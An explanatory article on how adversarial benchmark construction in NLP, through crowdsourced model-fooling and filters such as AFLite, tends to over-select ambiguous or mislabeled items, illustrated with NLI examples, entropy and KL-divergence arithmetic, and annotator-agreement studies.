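# How adversarial dataset collection over-samples and under-samples ambiguous items

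## Adversarial datasets and ambiguous items

An adversarial dataset is a collection of examples that researchers picked out, or had people write, because a machine-learning model got them wrong. Researchers use these datasets as tests that stay difficult for longer than ordinary ones, and to train models that are harder to fool. Building one means comparing a model's answers with a person's, but people also disagree with one another. When a model and an annotator disagree, the model may be wrong, or the item may just be ambiguous and a second careful annotator would have agreed with the model.

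Dataset builders know this, and many ask additional annotators to check each item, and then they discard the items on which those annotators disagree. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, pointed out that searching for disagreement with a model may leave a dataset with too many ambiguous items, while filtering for agreement among people may leave it with too few. The comparison is with naturalistic data, which people collect without a model in the loop.

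### Why researchers collect model failures

Ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models improve. The researchers who released GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, in 2018 judged that the methods of the day could not solve it. According to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), GLUE saturated within a year, meaning that scores reached the human level and no longer distinguished good models from better ones. By comparison, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that near-human scores took about 15 years on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven on the image collection ImageNet.

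Models also score well for the wrong reasons. The best-known case comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a text (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open (labeled "neutral") a second statement (the hypothesis). To build the SNLI dataset, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015) showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) then trained a simple word-based classifier on the workers' captions without the original ones. It picked the right label for 67% of SNLI's test items, while always choosing the most common label would score 34%.

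The classifier, which did not see the captions, relied on word choices that workers repeated. Workers tended to use "nobody" and "never" in contradictions, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" in entailments. SNLI's instructions probably encouraged the generic words by giving "There are animals outdoors" as a sample answer. NLI models that did see the captions depended on the same cues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 93% on the items the classifier had labeled correctly and 73% on the rest.

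Some researchers responded with adversarial filtering, in which an algorithm removes the easy items from an existing dataset. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced one such algorithm, AFLite, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) extended it to spurious cues that nobody had identified beforehand. Deleting items by hand can create new spurious cues. Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

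Other researchers ask people to fool a live model, called the adversary model. Adversarial NLI was built this way, and the Dynabench platform uses the same method. Dynabench's annotators look for examples "that a target model will misclassify, but that another person will not". This combines a search for disagreement with the model and a filter for agreement between people.

Developers of large language models now rarely report NLI scores. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3 was the only major release to include one. But few tasks have better records of how people disagree than NLI, and researchers still use those records. For example, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares 32 language models using items that have 100 human labels each.

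### One item and a hundred labels

One SNLI premise describes a person at sunrise who "is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them", and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". A reader who pictures a skydiver will choose entailment, while one who pictures a recreational paraglider will choose neutral because the text mentions neither a fall nor any danger. SNLI's five annotators split three to two for entailment. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for the item as part of their ChaosNLI dataset, of which 50 were entailment and 50 were neutral.

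Those shares are the item's label distribution, written p(y|x), where x is the item and y is a label. Here it is 0.5 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The gold label is the single label that a dataset records as correct. SNLI uses the label that at least three of five annotators chose, and *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes the same rule for the later MultiNLI corpus. So the parachute item's gold label is entailment. Because five votes split between two labels cannot tie, a new panel of five would have made the gold label neutral about half the time.

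A model that answers "neutral" here is marked wrong, even though about half of people would agree with it. This happens often with strong models. Madaan and colleagues read 40 predictions by the largest Llama 3.1 model that were marked wrong on MultiNLI, and found some room for interpretation in every one.

Entropy measures how spread out a label distribution is:

H = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

The sum runs over the labels. For the parachute item, each of the two labels contributes 0.5 × 1, so H is 1 bit. For an item that splits 90 to 10, the sum is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. Full agreement gives 0, and an even three-way split gives the maximum of 1.58. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the two items have entropies of 0.69 and 0.33.) Entropy rises quickly as labels begin to diverge from full agreement, so a 90/10 item, which most people would call nearly settled,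 already has almost half the entropy of an even two-way split.

To compare a model with the annotators one needs a second quantity, the KL divergence. If p is the annotators' distribution and q the one the model predicts, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

and the result is zero only when the two match. Suppose a model gives entailment 98% and neutral 2%. Where 90 of 100 annotators chose entailment, its divergence from them is 0.12 bits. On the parachute item it is 1.84 bits, about fifteen times as much. Overconfidence is cheap where people agree and expensive where they do not.

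Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. About 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence should be correct. On ambiguous items, calibration depends on whose label counts as correct. The 98% answer on the parachute item is right half the time when judged against a randomly chosen annotator. If the majority vote decides instead, a model that reproduced the annotators' label distribution perfectly would look underconfident, because it would assign 90% to the majority label on every 90/10 item and be right every time. Li and Michael note this problem and measure calibration both ways.

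### What else produces different labels

An item counts as ambiguous here only if careful annotators differ because more than one reading or judgment is reasonable, so two different labels do not by themselves prove ambiguity. Bowman and colleagues give an example in which the ambiguity comes from the task itself. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same event, and otherwise the correct label is neutral. They tied SNLI to photo captions largely to avoid this question.

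A label error is a gold label that careful annotators would reject. In another SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis says she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 annotators in ChaosNLI chose neutral, since a person can wear headphones without playing anything. The parachute item had the same three-to-two split among its original annotators, so only the larger sample distinguishes the two items.

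Annotators can also be careless. Bowman and colleagues caught some workers guessing at random and afterwards restricted the checking to about 30 people they trusted. Nie, Zhou and Bansal wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not judge annotators by their agreement with one another. Instead, they mixed in items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked anyone who missed too many of those.

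Finally, a hard item can still have one answer. In one Adversarial NLI item, the premise reports the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the hypothesis says that another individual "laid waste to" him. The adversary model answered neutral, apparently because it did not recognise the idiom, while both people who checked the item chose entailment. Adversarial collection is meant to find items like this. A tired annotator might also get it wrong, but an explanation would resolve the disagreement, unlike in the parachute example.

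In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a procedure around that difference. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. A month or more later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their reason. For instance, one annotator had accepted that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5, based on a text that says five or six cents, and later retracted this. The procedure removed 129 of 878 distinct labels and lowered the average per item from 1.76 to 1.5, so most of the variation remained after the annotators reviewed their own work. These figures do not describe NLI data in general, because earlier annotators had already disagreed on these items.

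Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same labels with a statistical model that has separate terms for the item, the annotator's stable habits, momentary lapses and differences of interpretation. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the others. When they counted as errors only the labels that an annotator later disowned, the odds of an error were somewhat lower on ambiguous items (a ratio of 0.68). Annotators in the minority on ambiguous items mostly meant the labels they gave. Some of the contrast is built in, because they identified the ambiguous items from the annotation patterns themselves. Their model also has a single term for an item's ambiguity and difficulty, so it would not distinguish the parachute from the idiom.

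The pattern also appears outside NLI. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports disagreement in over 30% of examples in two datasets of human preferences about language-model answers, and reports that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases.

### Disagreement that comes back

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement between annotators is only noise around one true answer. If it were, new annotators' ratings would scatter around the same point. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they dropped unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

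For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest: a single bell curve, and a mixture of as many bell curves as the ratings supported. They then compared how well each model predicted the ten held-out ratings. The mixture generally predicted them better, whereas a second curve fitted only to chance variation would have made the predictions worse. About 20% of the pairs had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and few had a third. In one pair, raters split over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

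The study shows that people split on a sizeable minority of items, and that a new group of people will reproduce the split. Most pairs had a single hump, so the study does not show that NLI is hopelessly subjective. The method also helps distinguish ambiguous items, which produce two humps, from hard items with one answer, which should produce a single wide hump.

Disagreement grew when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave raters more context, showing them single words, then sentences, then whole paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56, and the advantage of the mixture over the single curve rose from 0.11 for words to about 0.21 for sentences and stayed there for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain the variance but would not by itself produce a second peak. They call the result exploratory, and it is probably weak evidence on its own.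 Researchers now call this kind of disagreement human label variation. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) attributes it to ambiguity, plausible differences in interpretation and factors specific to the annotator.

### What the labels are for

Whether a dataset should contain such items depends on its purpose. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes a descriptive approach, which uses labels to survey what people believe, from a prescriptive one, in which annotators apply a single belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

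Three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the first group, which gave its personal feeling, any two members agreed on 74% of posts on average. In the second, which worked from detailed guidelines, they agreed on 94%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20 for the first group and 0.78 for the second. The third group received the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech, and scored 0.15. Telling people that a standard exists therefore did not improve agreement, but explaining the standard in detail improved it a great deal. This means that whether an item is ambiguous depends on the instructions. A rule that both sentences always describe the same event would settle the sinking boat example, but, as Bowman and colleagues observe, it would create some very odd contradictions elsewhere.

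On the descriptive view, a model should learn p(y|x), and a dataset without ambiguous items omits the cases where people disagree. Training on such a dataset gives the model no examples of an even split, and a test drawn from it cannot reveal that the model is certain about items that divide people. Increasing model size has not solved this problem on its own. *Lost in Inference* reports that the distance between models' and people's label distributions shrinks with scale but stays well above the distance between two groups of people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) finds a similar gap even after pooling the answers of all the models it covers.

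On the prescriptive view, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. The builder may then want to leave out items that still divide people, especially in a test where every question should have one defensible answer. But Li and Michael note that searching for arguable inputs can help refine the task definition, and a builder who discards them unread loses that benefit. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, since otherwise the link between rule and label is lost.

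NLI datasets fall between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Their instructions are brief and intuitive, as in an opinion survey, yet most have one gold label per item, as if a rulebook had determined it. Li and Michael openly take the descriptive approach. They assume that disagreement is inherent in the task and that a good model should reproduce it.

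## Why searching for model errors collects ambiguous items

A model normally learns by making its average loss on a training set as small as possible. The loss on one item is −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability the model gave to the annotator's label. An average depends on which inputs the training set happens to contain, so a model with a low average can still fail badly on other inputs. Robust optimization, the framework from which Li and Michael start, replaces the average with a worst case:

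min over q, max over D, of E[−log q(y|x)]

D is a distribution over inputs, chosen from an allowed set of distributions, and E averages over the inputs in D and the labels that annotators would give them. If the set includes every possible distribution, the maximizing D puts all its weight on the inputs with the highest expected loss. People who look for inputs that a model gets wrong do roughly the same thing by hand.

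### The worst inputs for a perfect model

Suppose a model already matches the annotators, so that q(y|x) = p(y|x) for every input. It cannot improve, but its loss is not zero. On the parachute item it gives 50% to entailment and 50% to neutral, so the loss is 1 bit whichever label the next annotator chooses. On an item where all annotators agree, the loss is zero. A perfect model's expected loss on each input equals the entropy of the label distribution, so it is highest on the inputs that annotators disagree about most. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) had already connected worst-case prediction with entropy in a more general setting.

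For an imperfect model, the expected loss on an item splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y|x) log₂ q(y|x) = H + KL(p‖q)

Training can't reduce the entropy H, which is a property of the item, but a better model could remove the KL divergence. The overconfident model that gave entailment 98% on the parachute item has an expected loss of 2.84 bits there, made up of 1 bit of entropy and 1.84 bits of KL divergence.

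A search for high loss ranks items by the sum of the two parts, so it can choose an ambiguous item over a useful one. Suppose every annotator labels a clear item contradiction, and the model gives that label only 60% probability. The loss is 0.74 bits, and training could remove all of it. If the same model gives the parachute item an even split, its loss there is 1 bit, and training could remove none of it. The search would pick the parachute item unless the model gave contradiction less than 50% on the clear item.

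The same arithmetic makes the objective less useful for training. If the most ambiguous item in a pool has an entropy of 1 bit, no model can bring the worst-case loss below 1 bit. A model that matches the annotators on the ambiguous items but assigns only 50% probability to the correct label on every clear one also has a worst-case loss of 1 bit, so it scores the same as a perfect model.

Li and Michael's correction is to subtract the annotators' entropy from the loss:

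min over q, max over D, of E[−log q(y|x) + log p(y|x)]

The quantity inside is now the KL divergence alone, so the clear item scores 0.74 bits and the parachute item scores zero. Subtracting the entropy does not change which model is best on a fixed set of inputs, because the entropy does not depend on the model. The subtraction only changes which inputs the search picks.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, make a similar correction for a different reason. They study models that must work under several possible test conditions, some noisier than others. In their example, one source always produces 0.1 and a second produces 0 or 1 with equal chance. A forecaster must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate of both means and is scored by squared error. The worst-case expected loss is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6.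 Both losses come from the second source, where even a perfect estimate would have an expected loss of 0.25. Minimizing the worst-case loss therefore means choosing 0.6, which is far from the first source's mean of 0.1. Agarwal and Zhang instead subtract, for each source, the lowest loss that either estimate achieves. The worst case is then 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so 0.3 becomes the better choice.

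They also give a case where subtraction does worse. Three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 on one distribution, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Subtraction selects the second model, although the third model's loss is only slightly higher on the first distribution and 0.5 lower on the other. This happens because the first model's loss of 0 is the baseline on the first distribution, even though that model fails completely on the other. Li and Michael's version avoids this by subtracting the entropy of people's labels instead of another model's loss. Calculating that entropy requires knowing p(y|x), which dataset builders can only approximate because it takes many labels per item.

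### A pool of 1,000 items

In practice a builder has one label from an annotator and one answer from the model, and keeps the item if they differ. If the model answers f, and p_f is the share of annotators who would give that label, the annotator disagrees with probability 1 − p_f. This splits in the same way as the loss did. With p_max as the share of the most popular label,

1 − p_f = (1 − p_max) + (p_max − p_f)

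The first bracket is disagreement that no answer could have avoided, and the second is the model's mistake.

For example, a pool might contain 900 clear items and 100 that split annotators 50 to 50, with one annotator labeling each item. On the ambiguous items, the model gives one of the two reasonable answers and the annotator chooses the other half the time, so the search keeps about 50 of them. The number of clear items it keeps depends on how good the model is.

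| Model's error rate on clear items | Clear items kept | Ambiguous items kept | Ambiguous share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 2% | 18 | 50 | 74% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 100% |

If a model fails on half the clear items, the search returns a fair sample of the pool. With any better model, the search returns too many ambiguous items, and the excess grows as the model improves, because clear mistakes run out while ambiguous items keep producing disagreements at the same rate. Even splits are the extreme case. If the 100 ambiguous items split 70 to 30 and the model always gave the majority answer, the search would keep 30 of them, and the ambiguous shares in the last three rows would be 25%, 63% and 100%.

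A better model collects no more ambiguous items from this pool than a weaker one, and perhaps slightly fewer, since a weak model will sometimes answer "contradiction" on the parachute item and disagree with everyone. But builders usually want a dataset of a certain size. To collect 1,000 disagreements, they would need to go through about 7,100 items with the 10% model and 20,000 with the perfect one, and every item they kept with the perfect model would be ambiguous.

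*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to wrong labels in image datasets. The share of mislabeled images among those that survive a screen equals their share in the pool, times the fraction of mislabeled images that survive, divided by the fraction of all images that survive. With the numbers from the second row, that is 0.10 × 0.5 / 0.14, or 36%.

Guo's measurements also support the most important assumption here, that better models mainly remove the clear items. Classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, let through a similar share of wrongly labeled images to classifiers for the larger ImageNet set (a median of 47% against 53%), but a far smaller share of correctly labeled ones. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels differ from the most common human choice, yet about half of the few images that survived the strictest screens were mislabeled.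 Requiring several models to fail has much the same effect as using a better model. Of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, against 11% overall. In a set of questions about photographs, the share with disputed answers rose from 19% to 66% when Guo kept only the questions that six models failed.

### Errors of stronger models

Comparisons between weak and strong models on the same items fit this account. In *Stands to Reason*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on whether an expression in a sentence is idiomatic or literal. For each model, three of the researchers read 15 answers marked wrong in each of two datasets and counted how many were actually valid because the gold label was wrong or the item was ambiguous. They found none for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and one out of 30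 for the next, which has 7 billion. For the three models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, the share of valid answers was between 33% and 60%.

The share did not rise steadily among the three larger models, but samples of 15 are too small to show whether it really rises with model size. Phelps and colleagues stress that few of the datasets' items are bad. Those items account for a large part of the larger models' apparent errors because these models make few mistakes.

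*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in a method that estimates a model's accuracy from a small number of well-chosen items. In a sentiment dataset, it found that a 70-billion-parameter model had a loss above 5 on 45 items, 75% of which were mislabeled. The method worked well when a 7-billion-parameter model chose the items instead. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) rescored fixed predictions about which sense of a word a sentence uses. The last round of label corrections raised the language models' scores by 1.7 to 3.8 points and the older supervised systems' scores by only 0.3 to 0.7.

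Most of this evidence concerns label errors, or label errors and ambiguity together, so it does not measure how fast ambiguous items accumulate. It does confirm that the yield of genuine model mistakes falls as models improve. In the earlier example, if annotators accidentally mislabel 1% of the 900 clear items, a search for errors by a model that is perfect on clear items will return those nine items and the 50 ambiguous ones, but no genuine model mistakes.

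*SABRE* (2026), a system for building tests of models that read images, keeps only the candidate items that a filtering model answers incorrectly. A wrong answer may come from an ambiguous question or an incorrect reference answer, so *SABRE* requires a person to verify every remaining item.

### The label is skewed too

The search also affects which label an ambiguous item carries. It keeps an item only when the annotator's label differs from the model's answer f, so the label f can never appear on a kept item. The other labels share out the remaining probability:

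chance of label k on a kept item = p_k / (1 − p_f), for every k other than f

Suppose 60% of annotators would label an item entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction, and the model predicts entailment. The search keeps the item only if the annotator disagrees with the model, which happens 40% of the time. The recorded label is then neutral with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%, and contradiction with probability 25%, but never entailment, the label most annotators would choose.

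With two labels, every item the search keeps has the label the model did not give. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on an item. If the model gives the majority label, the search keeps the item 30% of the time, always with the minority label. Without the search, a single annotator would give the minority label 30% of the time, and a majority vote of five would give it about 16% of the time. If the model gives the minority label, the search keeps the item 70% of the time and records the majority label, which is the kind of correction the builder was hoping for.

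The share of collected items with the minority label grows as models improve. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on each of 100 items, one person labels each item, and only the items where the model disagrees with the label are kept. A model that gives the majority answer on 60 items leaves 18 with the minority label and 28 with the majority label. A model that gives the majority answer on 90 leaves 27 and 7. If those 34 items went into a test without further checks, a later model that answered as most people do would get about four-fifths of them wrong.

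The formula applies equally to a clear item with an accidental wrong label, because a good model will also predict a different label for it. Guo points out that researchers clean datasets in the same way, by flagging items whose labels differ from a model's predictions and then correcting or discarding them. The 66-classifier screen identified wrong labels slightly better than a ranking by the classifiers' average confidence did (61% against 58% at the same number of images). A disagreement search therefore works much like a label-error detector, except that the dataset builder keeps the items it finds. Validators can reject some of these labels afterwards, but a minority label on an ambiguous item is harder for them to settle than an accidental error, because some of them will choose the same label.

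### People who write to fool a model

Everything so far assumes that annotators label items from a fixed pool and that each label is like a random draw from p(y|x). Li and Michael make the second assumption explicitly and call it a simplification. In practice, annotators differ consistently in how they read items, and one with unusual readings will disagree with the model more often and so supply a disproportionate share of the kept items. This effect is probably small for NLI. In the data that Chew and colleagues reanalysed, the tendency to depart from the consensus varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30).

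Assuming a fixed pool of items is a bigger problem, because people write the items in Adversarial NLI and on Dynabench. The proportion of ambiguous items therefore depends on what the writers find easy and what earns them money. Nie and colleagues gave each writer a text and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but would fool the model. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model assigned to each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. A writer who sees that the probabilities favor "neutral" can look for another serious mistake or adjust the wording until both "neutral" and the target label are defensible.

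Searching for model errors is likely to collect arguable items, partly because clear mistakes become harder to find as the model improves. In Adversarial NLI, the average number of tries per verified example rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the second, and the average time rose from 199 to 355 seconds. Writers also finished with a text as soon as the model's answer differed from the target label, before anyone had checked the hypothesis, so they could finish by writing an arguable one.

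Pay can strengthen the temptation to write ambiguous questions. For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues paid workers $0.75 to write five questions about a passage and mark the answers, plus $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so a worker who fooled the model all five times doubled their pay. If a question had two defensible answers, the worker earned the bonus whenever they marked one and the model chose the other. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions. The researchers discarded everything a worker had written if at least a fifth of the checked examples failed, but an occasional arguable question carried little risk.

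Other payment rules discourage ambiguous items. Nie and colleagues paid a bonus only when other people confirmed the writer's label, and *Models in the Loop* (2021) describes a similar rule for question answering. An item that splits people evenly passes a majority check about half the time, so its expected bonus is about half that of a clear mistake. A writer who cares only about the bonus should look for such items only if they take less than half as long to find. This favors what Li and Michael call "sure-fire model mistakes", and they suggest that the items writers found for Adversarial NLI may have been less ambiguous from the start. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) goes further by rewarding whole sets of questions, with prizes of $500, $250 and $100 for the writers whose sets scored highest on a measure that covers how adversarial the questions are and how well they discriminate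 between answerers.

But writers who aim for clear model errors will not always produce them. Chew and colleagues found that annotators mostly stand by their labels on ambiguous items, so feeling certain is a poor guide to whether other people will agree. The writer of the parachute hypothesis may have had a skydiver in mind and never noticed the second reading.

Writers adapt to the model. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions about the same passages with or without a model to fool. Questions beginning with "when", which BERT probably handled well, appeared 148 times in a sample of the ordinary questions and 103 times in an equally large sample of all the questions written against BERT. Among the questions that fooled it, there were 50. The first drop comes from how people wrote, and the second from selecting the successful attempts. *Collecting high-quality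 adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) recommends trial runs so that writers can form hypotheses about the model's weaknesses before collection starts. None of this shows whether the weaknesses writers settle on are clear mistakes or arguable questions.

The best hint that writers may prefer clear mistakes comes from visual question answering. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had workers ask questions about photographs until a model failed, which took about five tries on average. People agreed on answers more often in the resulting dataset, AdVQA, than in the ordinary VQA dataset. Guo had expected AdVQA to have more disputed answers than VQA but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that writers ask more specific questions because they have to make "crisp decisions" about whether the model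 has failed.

The instructions may matter too. AdVQA's writers judged whether the model's answer was wrong, which is a stricter test than whether it differed from their own. Someone who would choose "neutral" for the parachute item might still accept "entailment" as reasonable. However, AdVQA's figures describe the dataset after two validators had checked each question and the builders had removed invalid ones. These included ambiguous questions, such as what "the person" is doing when several people are doing different things. Removing them could explain the high agreement even if the writers had no preference for unambiguous questions.

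To separate the two explanations, researchers would need many labels for each of the writers' attempts, before validation removes any. Kaushik and colleagues' design already provides the right comparison, because the ordinary questions, all the adversarial attempts and the successful attempts come from the same passages. Annotators should disagree more about the full set of adversarial attempts than about the ordinary questions if writers turn to arguable items, and about as much or less if writers look for sure-fire mistakes. The successful attempts alone cannot settle this, because ambiguous items would be more common among the successes than the failures even if the writer had no preference for them. Varying the pay rule would test the incentive directly. For Adversarial NLI, Li and Michael suggest going back to the original unfiltered data.

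## Evidence that model-based filters keep contested items

Researchers have found that models do worse on items that divide people, and that filtering a dataset against a model lowers annotator agreement on the items that remain. We would expect both patterns if searching for model errors favors ambiguous items. However, most of these studies had only three or five labels per item, too few to tell an ambiguous item from a hard or mislabeled one. Their results therefore concern contested items, meaning items that annotators labeled differently for any reason.

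### Model accuracy where people disagree

The 100 labels for the parachute item come from ChaosNLI, which covers 4,645 items. Nie, Zhou and Bansal took 1,514 of them from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI, using only items where exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. The other 1,532 are the whole development set of αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains how one observation led to another.

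Items that split their original annotators three to two mostly stayed contested when more people labeled them. In the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, their average entropy was 0.80 bits, about that of a 76 to 24 split. A pilot collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items whose original annotators all agreed, and the average entropy was 0.31 bits, about that of a 94 to 6 split. Labeling mistakes could explain most of that smaller figure, because ChaosNLI's annotators got only about 92% of the near-unanimous test items right.

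The most common label in the larger samples differed from the original gold label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. It also differed for 11% of the αNLI items, which originally had a single label each.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal then trained nine language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and sorted the items by entropy into five groups of roughly equal size. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least. In the group with the least agreement, most models scored below 60%, and some did no better than always choosing the most common label. A search that kept the items models got wrong would therefore keep about five items from the most contested group for every one from the least contested.

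Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the majority label on an evenly split item is close to random. A second group of 100 annotators labeled 200 items from each part, which gave an estimate of human performance. On the MultiNLI items, the second group's majority label matched the first group's 86% of the time but matched the original gold label only 66% of the time. RoBERTa-large, one of the best models, matched the gold label on 67% of the MultiNLI items and the first group's majority label on 64%.

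The model did as well as a hundred people when scored against the gold labels, but the larger sample shows that it was about 22 points worse. It made real mistakes on these items, but comparing its answers with the gold labels could not separate those mistakes from errors in the labels. A search for disagreement with the gold labels would have returned about as many items if it had used the second group of people instead of the model.

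These items are not typical of NLI data. The SNLI and MultiNLI parts exclude items on which four or five annotators agreed. The αNLI part excludes nothing, but αNLI was itself built with a form of adversarial filtering. Still, accuracy fell as entropy rose in both cases.

### How AFLite selects items

AFLite, the filtering algorithm from *WinoGrande*, needs no new labels. It compares the gold labels that a dataset already has with the predictions of many small classifiers, in these steps:

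1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data (10% for SNLI) and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. Split the remaining items at random into a training portion and a held-out portion. Train a simple linear classifier on the first and let it predict the labels of the second. Do this for many random splits, typically 64.
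3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that matched its gold label.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number (10,000 for SNLI), as long as they score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on what is left, until too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

AFLite removes a clear item as soon as the representation makes its label easy to predict, but whether it removes a contested item depends largely on chance. Suppose that nearly all the classifiers predict neutral for the parachute item. Its five original annotators split three to two for entailment, so its score is close to 0 and AFLite keeps it in every round. If they had split three to two for neutral, its score would be close to 1 and AFLite would remove it. For the same reason, about half of the evenly split items in the pool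 of 1,000 stayed. If the classifiers' predictions are instead divided about evenly between the two labels, the score is around 0.5 and AFLite keeps the item whichever label it has.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* contains an early sign that model-based filters keep contested items. On the full SNLI development set, RoBERTa scored 92.6% and people scored 88.1%. Human accuracy fell to 82.3% after filtering with representations from an older, weaker model, to 80.3% with BERT's, and to 77.8% with RoBERTa's. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the set filtered with its own representations. The paper concludes that the filtered set is "somewhat harder even for humans", though much less so than for models, and acknowledges that the algorithm may remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

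These numbers could reflect ambiguity in the surviving items as well as difficulty. The researchers calculated the human score from SNLI's five original labels and did not test new readers, so it measures how often annotators agreed with the gold label. Either ambiguity or difficulty could lower that agreement.

In an apparent exception from the same paper, AFLite removed most of the points whose labels the researchers had deliberately flipped in a test on artificial data. The flipped points also carried an artificial cue to the label, so the classifiers could probably predict even the wrong labels. An accidental error in SNLI usually has no such cue, so AFLite would tend to keep it.

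### Agreement after filtering with 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured agreement directly. They ran AFLite with 18 different adversary models on SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Because they were studying test sets, they trained the small classifiers only on training data and used them to filter the validation sets. They also dropped the limit on removals per round, and in most cases the first round removed more than half of the validation items.

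SNLI and MultiNLI record five labels for each validation item, so Phang and colleagues could calculate how many annotators agreed with each gold label. The values below are for five of the 18 adversaries, from weakest to strongest.

| Adversary model | Its accuracy on the full MultiNLI set | Agreement on surviving MultiNLI items | Agreement on surviving SNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full set) | – | 88.5% | 88.1% |
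| MiniBERTa (smallest) | 60.2% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-base | 82.7% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| BERT-large | 85.5% | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa-large (version 3) | 90.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Agreement on the retained items falls almost steadily as the adversary improves. Agreement on the items that AFLite removed in its first round was about 91% for MultiNLI and 90% for SNLI, regardless of the adversary. The items that models found easiest were also easy for people. Stronger adversaries did not consistently leave fewer items in these two datasets, so a smaller, more extreme sample does not fully explain the trend.

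An average agreement of 73.2% is low, given that the minimum is 60%, because an item needs three matching labels out of five to have a gold label. At least 34% of the surviving items must be three-to-two splits, even if all the others split four to one, and at most 33% can be unanimous. In the full development sets, about 15% of SNLI items and 16% of MultiNLI items are three-to-two splits, judging by how many items qualified for ChaosNLI. The strongest filter therefore at least doubled their share.

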